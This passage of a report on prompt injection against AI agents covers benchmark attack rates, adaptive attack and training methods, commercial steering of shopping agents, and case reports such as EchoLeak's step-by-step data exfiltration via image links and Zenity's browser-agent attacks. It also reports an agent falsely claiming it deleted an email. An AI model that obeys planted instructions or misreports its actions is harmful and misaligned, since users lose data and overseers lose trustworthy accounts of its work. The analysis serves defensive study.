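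The 63 percent in the worked example is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula implies, and one who can tell which agents are vulnerable will not waste attempts on the others.

### The developers' own figures

Developers publish such rates in system cards, the test reports they release with a model. The table gathers results from press coverage of those reports. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and for Opus 4.8 in coding come from VentureBeat. Those for Opus 5, released in July 2026, come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that also gives the comparison with Opus 4.8. The OpenAI figure comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Anthropic published its own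 chart for the Claude for Chrome browser extension.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | 1 | Unclear | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 15 | Unclear | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Unclear | Unclear | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests with outside content | Each counted separately | Unclear | 3.77% |
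| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, 28 scenarios | 1 | Unclear | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same | 15 | Unclear | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | Off | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same | 1 | On | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | On | 57.1% |
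| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude for Chrome, adaptive attacker | Each counted separately | Off | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The same | Each counted separately | On | 1.4% |

The safeguards are defences that the developer adds around the model, such as programs that check what it reads for injections. They made a large difference in most of these tests but a modest one after 200 attempts. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who credited a near-zero rate to the model, the checking programs and Claude Code's auto mode together. The browser result for Opus 5 should not count as evidence about the model alone.

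Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios also does not show that attacks never succeed. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, a true attack success rate of 2.3 percent would produce no successes about one time in twenty. The scenarios are not a random sample, and nobody knows how to draw one, because the relevant population includes pages that attackers have not written yet.

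The failure rates of 3.77 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2 percent for Opus 5 are not directly comparable, since they come from different attacks and scenarios. It is more informative to compare Sol's rates within OpenAI's report. Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, in which a user types the attack into the chat, and on 3.77 percent of attacks that arrived through outside content. Terra and Luna, the other versions of GPT-5.6, failed on 3.32 and 2.94 percent of attacks through outside content. Some of the gap between Sol's two rates may come from differences in the attacks, but it fits the expectation that outside content is the harder channel to defend.

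### Why a defence can pass a fixed test and fail an adaptive one

As with training, a good average result is weak evidence about the worst case. A fixed test measures how often a set of prepared texts works on the defended agent, but an attacker who can revise the text will look for the version that works best. A filter that recognises the usual phrases can block every text in the test and still leave the agent as vulnerable as before to that attacker.

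Software can revise the planted text. In one method that He and colleagues use, a language model writes several versions of the text and the tester runs the agent on each. A second model scores how close the agent came to the forbidden action. The program drops the weakest versions, rewrites the best ones and repeats, for up to 250 attempts on each task. Another method keeps a varied population of texts and produces new ones from them, eight per generation for 31 generations.

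As the title of Nasr, Carlini and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) suggests, a defender has to choose a defence before the attacker decides how to get round it. Dziemian and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that adaptive attacks easily bypass defences that had reported attack success rates of zero. Because Dhouib and colleagues got their good result against prepared attacks, it is only a first check.

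Some later work suggests that adaptive attackers don't always win. He et al. trained agents with their own method, then tested them against both prepared attacks and attackers who kept rewriting their attempts. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the prepared attacks worked less than half a percent of the time on average, while the adaptive attackers succeeded on up to 10 percent of tasks (4 of 40). This is a real improvement on defences that fail completely, but the adaptive attacks came from two search methods with about 250 tries each, and a person with more time might succeed more often.

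### Training on more attacks

Developers defend a model by running an automated attacker against it, collecting the texts that succeed, and training the model to finish the user's task despite them. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that training on a larger collection of attacks can make an agent easier to hijack. Pope's comparison with ping-pong assumed that developers can always counter a successful attack with such training.

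They compared two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which each train a language model to write injections by rewarding it whenever one works. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and collected 4,282. They then trained fresh copies of the model on each collection and attacked them in three ways that the training had not included. They repeated the experiment with a version of Meta's Llama and with two training methods. Supervised training has the model copy correct behaviour, and reinforcement learning rewards it for completing the user's task without doing the attacker's. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks.

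| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's texts | Trained on PISmith's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four rows, but this is weak evidence that more attacks are worse. On Llama the two collections were almost the same size, 1,783 texts against 1,671, so those rows hardly test the idea. The Qwen rows do test it, but their results conflict. The finding rests mainly on the gap between 11 and 19 tasks. Zorz notes that He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The experiment does show that the number of successful attacks in a training set is a poor predictor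 of how well the resulting defence will work.

He and colleagues attribute this to the tools repeating themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as pretending the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning its reward by using that trick everywhere. Both tools include measures meant to force variety, but these measures respond to differences in wording. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick may learn to resist it but remain vulnerable to others.

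To test this, they had a language model identify the strategies in each collection, then rate from 0 to 1 how fully those strategies accounted for attacks the tools had never seen. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.20 early in training, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two rounds. They then built a tool with an added reward,

r = A(τ) × (1 − E),

where A(τ) is 1 if the attack worked and E is the same rating for the new attack. A working attack earns more if known strategies do not account for it. This tool reached about 0.60. A language model did the rating, so the scores are rough, but the contrast is large and supports the explanation better than the hijacking counts do.

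Training also reduced usefulness. Llama-8B completed 40 percent of ordinary tasks before training and only 15 or 16 percent after the supervised version. Its counts in the table may be low partly because it became worse at tasks in general.

### Attacks that change the result of the right task

Zhang and colleagues at Amazon tested attacks that leave the agent's task in place but tamper with its result, whereas the attacks described so far mostly gave the agent an extra task. In one case, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over damaged goods and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains a false claim that supports a refund of $1,074.99. An agent that believes the claim still does the user's task with the expected tool, but it pays too much.

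The outcome is the same whether or not the buyer's text contains an instruction. Zhang and colleagues therefore count outside content as an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. The buyer may report what broke, for example, but may not decide what the platform owes. In all of the study's 90 cases, the user's request names the record or procedure that settles the question, so the agent can always resolve the conflict. An agent in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem cannot, because the true and false worlds look identical to it.

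They wrote 1,343 attacks, each using one kind of claim, and ran them on five models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. The table shows the average success rates without a defence and with a program that looks for injections in tool outputs and removes them.

| What the planted text is about | In the refund case, the buyer | No defence | With removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Asks for the larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
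| The rule for deciding | Cites a policy that does not exist | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | Warns of trouble if the refund is smaller | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | Claims the system can't process less | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of what the agent sees | Says the displayed sum leaves something out | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The facts | States the larger sum as the authorised one | 18.6% | 12.1% |

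The removal program stopped most attacks that asked for something, but it missed most of those that misstated a fact or the meaning of a number, because these read like ordinary business correspondence. The same happened when Zhang and colleagues reworded the attacks to make them harder to detect. Without a defence, the models were not consistently worse at resisting false claims than at resisting requests.

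A defence that restricts which tools the agent may use, and how, lowered the attack success rate only from 17.0 percent to 15.4 percent, because a tampered refund still uses the permitted refund tool. Designs that do not rely on the model to resist the attack can also fail here if they check the type of action but not the source of each value.

These attacks succeeded 11.1 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a defence, compared with 1.0 percent of attempts in Gray Swan's contest. This doesn't establish that tampering is eleven times as effective, because the contest's figure includes beginners' failures and requires concealment, while a review removed unsuitable attacks from Zhang and colleagues' set. It is safer to conclude that a low score against one kind of attack doesn't show that a model resists another. Most published scores measure resistance to attacks that ask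 the model to do something new.

### Whether each generation is more robust

Newer models have tended to resist injection better than older ones. On the same Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6. TechFeed reports that the benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. Google's models seem to have improved as well, since the attacks left over from the 2026 contest worked 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the collection included attacks chosen for having beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro but none chosen for beating Gemini 3 Pro.

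The improvement has not been steady. Without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had the same attack success rate in Anthropic's browser test, 13.8 percent. New safeguards reduced both to about 2 percent, so nearly all the progress came from software around the model. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in its vulnerability to attack, although Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark.

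More intelligent models aren't necessarily more resistant either. In the contest, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation, −0.31, between attack success rates and scores on a test of difficult science questions, and with so few models, chance could easily account for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85 percent on the science test, but attackers succeeded on 8.5 percent of attempts against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. The developer's training seemed to matter more than intelligence.

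Comparing results from different system cards can make models look as if they are getting worse. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding test, while Opus 4.8 failed 7 percent of single attempts in another, most likely because the later attacker was stronger. Comparisons that show progress are unreliable for the same reason, unless the attacks stay fixed. But fixed attacks become less informative as developers learn to resist them, and the Gray Swan benchmark draws on a set of 1,130 attack patterns that attackers did not revise for Opus 5.

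The optimists are therefore right that agents are becoming harder to attack, at least those from the companies that have invested most in resistance. The results support the view that developers can reduce an outsider's influence through training and filtering, which is more than many critics expected in 2023. But principals still don't control what their agents see, and the gain can disappear as agents are used more. If the success rate per attempt falls from 0.5 to 0.2 percent while agents face two and a half times as many attacks, the number of successful attacks stays the same.

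### From a simulation to a real mailbox

The earlier exposure calculation multiplied the number of hostile texts an agent reads by the chance p that each one works. Simulations estimate only p, because the tester decides how many hostile texts the agent reads. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's figures measure successful attempts in a test, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

The estimate of p also depends on conditions that may not hold outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues paired each attack with a task it could affect, whereas a real attacker would often plant text that the agent never reads during a suitable task. Entrants in the contest knew exactly what the agent was doing. Both conditions make the tests harder for the agent than ordinary use.

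Other design choices make the attacks in these experiments milder. The contest allowed the attacker one message and the agent one turn, so attackers could not build up an agent's trust over several exchanges. Chu found that none of the benchmarks in a survey of 116 papers tested attacks that an agent saves in one session and acts on in a later one. Only one person classified the papers, and the survey ended in April 2026, but the gap is serious for agents that keep memories between sessions.

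A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, as Soares warned in 2023. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". It advises reading the results alongside its findings on whether the model recognised that it was being evaluated. Those tests concern the model's own conduct, but a model might recognise a simulated mailbox just as easily.

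An attack success rate also counts every forbidden action equally. In the contest, an agent that hid a reminder about a deadline counted as much as one that put a backdoor in a company's software. Two agents with the same rate could therefore expose their owners to very different losses, depending on what each has permission to do.

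## Experiments with content from sellers, publishers and defenders

A hotel that wants an agent's booking can cut its price, describe itself as a travellers' favourite, or pay to appear first in the search results. Any of these ordinary commercial practices may change what the agent books, without the hotel planting a command in its page.

A lower price, the word "favourite" and a paid position at the top of the list can influence an agent in different ways. The lower price informs the agent of a fact that matters to the user. The word "favourite" may carry a little information, but the hotel chose it to persuade, and it might work on a human traveller too. The paid position is no evidence that the hotel is good. If the agent books the first hotel simply because it comes first, the placement has steered the agent. In practice these effects overlap, since a search engine may also rank hotels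 by quality. Experimenters separate them by shuffling the order at random.

### Position, badges and ratings

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, published in 2025, describes a mock shopping site built for this purpose. The researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They analysed roughly 3,800 to 4,000 choices by each of three models, using a standard model in which a product with score Uᵢ sells with probability

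P(i) = exp(Uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ).

A badge that adds b to the score multiplies the odds of a sale by eᵇ. For Claude Sonnet 4, the site's "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06, enough to raise a product's chance of selection from 10 to 24 percent. The score fell by 1.62 for each unit of the logarithm of price, so the badge could offset a price

exp(1.06 / 1.62) ≈ 1.92

times as high. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the badge was worth a price increase of 138 percent. A "sponsored" label slightly reduced sales with all three models, as *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports, so the agents did discount advertising.

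Favoring endorsed products may be reasonable, since the agent had no information that the researchers had assigned the badges at random. The effect of position is harder to justify. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5 percent of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. Neither telling the agents to ignore position nor replacing the web page with a plain text list substantially reduced the effect. A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues lists the same patterns, with examples from newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

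Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, added a comparison with people. They ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models. In each trial, a model chose between two products from a mock shop. In some trials they added a sentence to one product, such as "This product is a best seller!" Thirty people each made 50 choices from the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen.

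| Feature | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen first | 4.0 | 16.7 | −9.2 | −2.0 |
| Higher rating | 5.0 | 61.8 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | 24.5 | 32.5 | 33.8 |
| Added sentence | 9.9 | 13.4 | 37.2 | 31.2 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more biased than people on every measure. But nine of the 17 models responded less to the added sentence than people did. The largest effects, up to 62 points for GPT-4o, come from pairs with equal prices and ratings, which the human participants never saw.

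"Biased" is also a questionable word for the effects of price and rating. If two products seem equally good, a careful shopper buys the cheaper one every time, which would register as an effect of nearly 100 points. Llama 4 Maverick's 93-point preference for the cheaper of two equally rated products may therefore be reasonable.

### How much a sentence is worth

When two products are nearly tied, even a very weak reason can decide every choice, so the share of choices says little about how strong the reason was. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the strength in money. They added a sentence to one of two matched products and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. If S(g) is the share of choices it wins when it costs a fraction g more than its rival, the sentence's price-equivalent is

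PE = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½.

They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines. These are the results for GPT-4o and headphones.

| Text added to the product | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" (the rival's text: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it") | 22.3% |
| "Recommended by audio experts" | 19.8% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" | 12.9% |
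| A neutral sentence | 2.0% |
| "Only a few left in stock" | 1.6% |
| A percentage where the rival has the equivalent fraction | 0.0% |

The best-seller claim was worth about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. Both this claim and the experts' recommendation may inform as well as persuade, since a user might want to know either fact. GPT-4o's response also depended on relevance. On a coffee machine, praise from audio experts was worth only 1.9 percent, compared with 21.6 percent for a recommendation suited to coffee machines.

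The sentences about keeping and returning the product state the same fact, so the 22 percent premium can't come from a difference in information. Psychologists have long known that this kind of framing works on people, which makes it persuasion in the everyday sense. Llama-3.3-70B paid nothing extra for it, so not all language models have this weakness.

The percentages are rough. They changed by up to about 8 percentage points when Buecheler and colleagues reworded the agent's task, and each category had only six pairs of products. Price-equivalents also depend on how strongly price affects a model's choices. Amazon's Nova Micro kept buying some products at more than double the price of their rivals, which mainly shows that price had little effect on its choices.

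Most of the models in that experiment were old by the time it appeared. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. In a simulated grocery shop, 3,600 agents each made six choices. Some agents saw a preselected product and others saw a social-influence cue, which appeals to what other people do.

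Both the preselected product and the social cue influenced the agents. With more step-by-step reasoning, agents were less likely to accept the preselected product, mainly among the larger models, and more likely to follow the social cue, mainly among the smaller ones. One possible explanation is that agents can treat a claim about other shoppers as evidence when they reason, while a preselected box gives them no reason to choose the product. If so, more reasoning would protect agents against some kinds of steering but not against persuasion.

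### Markets with agents on both sides

A web page is the same for every visitor unless its owner changes it, but a seller's agent can answer each buyer individually. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated such a market at Microsoft. Agents for up to 100 customers looked for a restaurant or a building contractor among up to 300 businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for one of the offers. A customer's benefit was

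U = V × F − P,

where P is the price paid, V is what a suitable purchase is worth to the customer, and F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't.

When the software showed each buying agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred also reduced customers' total benefit, by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

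Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses lie in their descriptions, with invented awards, made-up customer reviews and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two small open models paid the dishonest businesses more. But in some conditions Sonnet 4.5 always accepted the first offer it received, which favored whichever seller replied fastest. Across all the models, agents chose the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third.

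Taking the first offer doesn't hurt the customer if the later ones are no better, so these percentages don't measure harm. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit partly explains why longer lists led to worse purchases, since early offers are more likely to come from unsuitable businesses when the list is longer. If real buying agents behave this way, a restaurant could gain more by replying faster than by improving its food.

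### Pages rewritten for AI readers

Website owners have long adjusted their pages to rank well in search engines. Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, is the same practice aimed at AI systems that read several pages and write one answer. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026) traces the research to work from 2024 by Aggarwal and colleagues, who tried making the tone more authoritative, adding citations and smoothing the prose. Others use a computer search to find wording that will raise a product's ranking, then append it to the product description.

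Researchers have since automated much of this. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) describes 15 rewriting strategies, each a ready-made prompt for a language model. Yuan (2026), in *AgenticGEO*, built a system that keeps revising its strategies. Yuan also trained a second model to predict how the AI search engine will respond, so the system needs fewer real queries. Yuan says GEO aims to gain visibility "by strategically manipulating source content", although the system is also meant to improve the content.

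Gains in laboratory tests may not carry over to real searches. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) points out that earlier tests mostly gave the rewritten page directly to the model. On the web, a search engine has to find the page first, and a rewrite that makes the model favor a page could also make that page harder to find.

In the experiment on the mock shopping site, a second AI working for one seller saw the page and each product's sales, then rewrote that seller's description. It was told not to invent features. When the researchers repeated the 200 shopping trials, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points. Buecheler and colleagues likewise found that 12 truthful versions of one description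 had price-equivalents ranging from 2.3 to 8.0 percent.

A truthful rewrite may help the user if it brings out a feature the user needs, but the benefit is less clear once every seller does it. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work in which specially written pages made commercial AI search assistants promote one product and disparage its competitors. As more sellers joined in, the assistants recommended all of the products less often. Each seller had a reason to take part, but they would have done better if none of them had.

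### Whether a swayed buyer is out of control

A shopping agent is useful only if sellers' prices and features can change what it buys, so it would be odd to say that its operator loses control whenever this information affects a purchase.

Persuasion is a harder case because human buyers are open to it too. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. Participants chose sponsored e-books much more often when a chatbot promoted them than when the books appeared as ordinary search placements. When later offered a choice between the book and one dollar, those who had talked to the chatbot were not significantly less likely to keep the book, so there was no measurable sign that they valued it less.

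Researchers disagree about whether agents are easier to manipulate than people. Studies have tested both on dark patterns, which are web designs that trick or pressure visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), dark patterns worked on people 31 to 33 percent of the time and on agents more than 70 percent of the time, and they worked better on larger models and on those that reasoned more. *SusBench* (2025) found almost no difference between people and agents. Its 29 human participants avoided the dark patterns 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 62.4 to 68.3 percent for five agents. People fell for about a third of the dark patterns in both studies, so the results differ only for agents. The studies used different sites and agents, so neither result should be applied to agents in general.

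On this evidence, an agent open to persuasion is at best about as reliable as a human buyer. That falls short of the complete control the optimists claimed, but it doesn't make delegating to the agent a mistake. Principals can also limit some persuasion by saying what they want. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of those recommendations almost disappeared. But the instruction to ignore position had little effect on the mock shopping site. Steering by position more plausibly counts as a loss of control, because it doesn't serve the user's purposes and continues after the user has forbidden it.

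A tester can change one thing at a time to see whether an agent is using good judgement or being steered. The agent's choice should stay the same when the tester shuffles the list, delays a reply or rewords a fact. It should change when the price rises or a feature the user asked for disappears. Both checks are needed because an agent that always bought the same brand would pass the first and fail the second. The agent should also give less weight to a claim about popularity or expert approval if it can check the claim and finds no support.

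How much a failure matters depends on what it costs the user:

loss = U(best available option) − U(chosen option).

An agent that always takes the first of several equally good offers loses nothing by this measure. Bansal and colleagues could calculate benefits because they had assigned each customer's needs and values. Most shopping experiments don't give the agent these details about the user, so they can show that a sentence or a position changed the purchase, but not whether the user was worse off.

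### Text that stops an intruder

The owner of a computer network can use text in the same way against an agent that breaks in. Tracebit is a security company that sells decoys, such as fake passwords that raise an alarm when an intruder reads them. Its *Context Bombs* (2026) describes an experiment in which it put text in a decoy to trigger the safety rules of the intruder's AI model. The text for Claude and Gemini mentioned dangerous biological topics, and the text for three Chinese models mentioned, in Chinese, subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

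The company built an imitation of a corporate cloud account with about 300 resources and ten attack routes. It gave each agent a low-level password and told it to explore the account and cause as much impact as it could without destroying anything. Across 152 runs, agents completed at least one route in 91 percent of ordinary runs and 15 percent of runs with the text.

| Model | Measure | Ordinary runs | Runs with the text |
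|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gained full administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Gained full administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Completed any route | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Completed any route | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Completed any route | 80% | 22% |

This text only steered the agent, because it contained no information about the network or the agent's task. A stranger used safety controls set by the model's developer or provider to defeat another principal's instructions. The result was good in this case because the agent was attacking the stranger's network.

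Tracebit now offers the technique to its customers, so it has an interest in the result. It first tried many texts in a smaller simulation and kept only those that worked. The ordinary runs had no decoy, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy. A decoy with harmless contents would probably not have stopped so many attacks, though. As Help Net Security noted, Tracebit has not tested models stripped of their safety training, and a serious attacker might well use one.

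Attackers can use this method too. Tracebit took the idea partly from malware containing text that makes AI security tools refuse to examine it. A stranger could try the same thing on an agent doing legitimate work by emailing it a sentence that makes its model stop working. Agents run by Tracebit's own customers may also read the decoys and stop working, so the company suggests that customers choose texts aimed at models they don't use.

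## Cases in which outside text redirected a deployed agent

Case reports describe attacks on products that people already used, so they show whether attacks that work in simulations can also work on real products. The cases differ in how far the attack got. In a demonstration, researchers redirect a real product using their own accounts, and usually tell its maker before they publish. An attack in use is text planted to redirect other people's agents. A case has a confirmed victim if the text worked and somebody lost data, money or control of an account.

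The most detailed reports are demonstrations, and EchoLeak is the fullest of them.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds what it finds to the model's context. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but the mailboxes it searches can contain email from anyone.

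In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security built a working attack on this arrangement. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how they sent an employee one email from outside the organisation, after which the attack succeeded without any mistake by the employee.

1. The email passed Microsoft's filter for prompt injections, because the researchers had worded its instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient.
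2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work. The email touched on so many workplace subjects that Copilot's search returned it as relevant.
3. The model followed the email's instructions. It took the most sensitive information in its context and put it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software tried to display the image, which sent the address, and the information in it, to a server the researchers controlled.

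Microsoft had two further safeguards. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and the page it ran on loaded images only from approved sites. The researchers found a kind of link that Copilot missed and an approved Microsoft service that would relay image requests to unapproved sites.

Security specialists call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything. The employee does have to use Copilot, which Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reasonably assume happens at least occasionally. According to Ravia, no setting available to the customer's administrators would have prevented the attack.

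Copilot could do little beyond writing an answer for an employee to read. It couldn't send an email, for example. But displaying the answer also sent a request to the internet, and that was enough to leak whatever Copilot had retrieved. A deployer who listed Copilot's tools to work out what a stranger's text could make it do would probably have missed this risk and expected a bad answer at worst.

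The researchers knew the attack had worked because they were watching their own server. A real victim would have seen at most a broken image. The email also told its reader never to refer to it, so Copilot didn't list the email among its sources.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to do anything. The public learned of it on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft said that no customers had been harmed. It was well placed to check, because the attack sent stolen data through one of its own services, but outsiders cannot verify the claim. The flaw had been open for at least four months in a product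 that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024.

EchoLeak was less novel than its publicity suggested. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, which a researcher reported in February 2024. An email made Copilot gather private messages and hide them in a link, but nothing leaked unless the user clicked it. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim Security had found EchoLeak, which needed no click. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. All of these attacks relied on access to private data, exposure to a stranger's text and some way to send data out.

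### Other agents with access to a mailbox

On its own, OpenAI's deep research can do little worse than write a misleading report, but users can connect it to Gmail. In a demonstration called ShadowLeak, researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to find sensitive messages, put their contents in a web address, and visit it. Deep research did this from OpenAI's servers, so, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the visit might leave no trace in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring software. OpenAI could have recorded what the agent read and did, but the firm whose data leaked could not. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

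An outsider can sometimes redirect an agent just by asking. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw and had their own email accounts and fictitious secrets. One of them, Jarvis, had an email containing a social security number and bank details. It refused to give the number to someone who had no right to it, but forwarded the whole email unredacted when the same person asked for that instead. Another agent, Ash, gave 124 email records to a researcher who described the request as an urgent bug fix.

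Ash also gave a false account of its actions. A researcher told it to delete a confidential email, but it lacked the tools to do so. It reset its local mail program instead and reported that the problem was solved, while the email remained in the online inbox. An agent's summary of its actions may be wrong, so an owner who wants to know what it did needs a log kept by other software.

### Browser agents

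SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reported that researchers from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, showed attacks on five agents that work in a browser at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The researchers planted text in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts.

| Agent | What the planted text made it do |
|---|---|
| Comet | Give the attackers control of the PC; steal every password in a password manager |
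| Atlas | Get a cheap Amazon order exchanged for an Xbox; make private code projects public |
| Claude's browser extension | Send phishing emails; use one-time codes from the user's mail to log in to accounts |
| Edge with Copilot | Open a website that ran malware |
| Chrome with Gemini | Delete servers rented from Amazon |

The attack on the PC began with one calendar invitation and took about five seconds. It worked because Comet could read and write files on the user's computer. Attackers can easily use invitations because most calendars accept them from strangers.

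Several of these actions used abilities that legitimate tasks also require. The agent in the hotel example had to open the newest email and copy a code from it to finish the booking. Claude's extension did the same for an attacker, so entering a login code sent by email no longer showed that the user was logging in.

The makers' responses varied widely. Google corrected every flaw that Zenity reported and paid a $1,000 reward, and Perplexity stopped the attack on the PC. According to SC Media, the four companies other than Google said that they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, already knew of them or didn't think them worth fixing. OpenAI had announced a few weeks earlier that it was retiring Atlas. Demonstrations on a conference stage are chosen for effect, and the coverage doesn't include how many attempts each one took. But in June the security company LayerX had also gotten several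 AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, to ignore their safeguards (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

An attacker can also forge the user's request. The security company Manifold found that another extension in the same browser could start one of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, such as reading the user's Gmail, as though the user had clicked a button. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, grouped this finding with three other pieces of research from about ten days in July 2026 and argued that all four revealed a single flaw. The other three are less similar than that suggests: one planted false memories by email, one counted changes to the services that agents connect to, and one concerned a model whose weights had been altered.

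As with the "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found, the agent receives the attacker's choice as the user's own request, so a model's resistance to outside content doesn't help. Anthropic had already limited what other extensions could request, but Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reported Manifold's view that this did not change which extensions could make requests. Anthropic closed Manifold's reports as resolved. The Hacker News (2026) then examined the current version, confirmed that the flaw remained, and found no fix as of July 14.

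In the default mode, the user still had to approve the forged task. In the mode that skips approvals, it ran at once.

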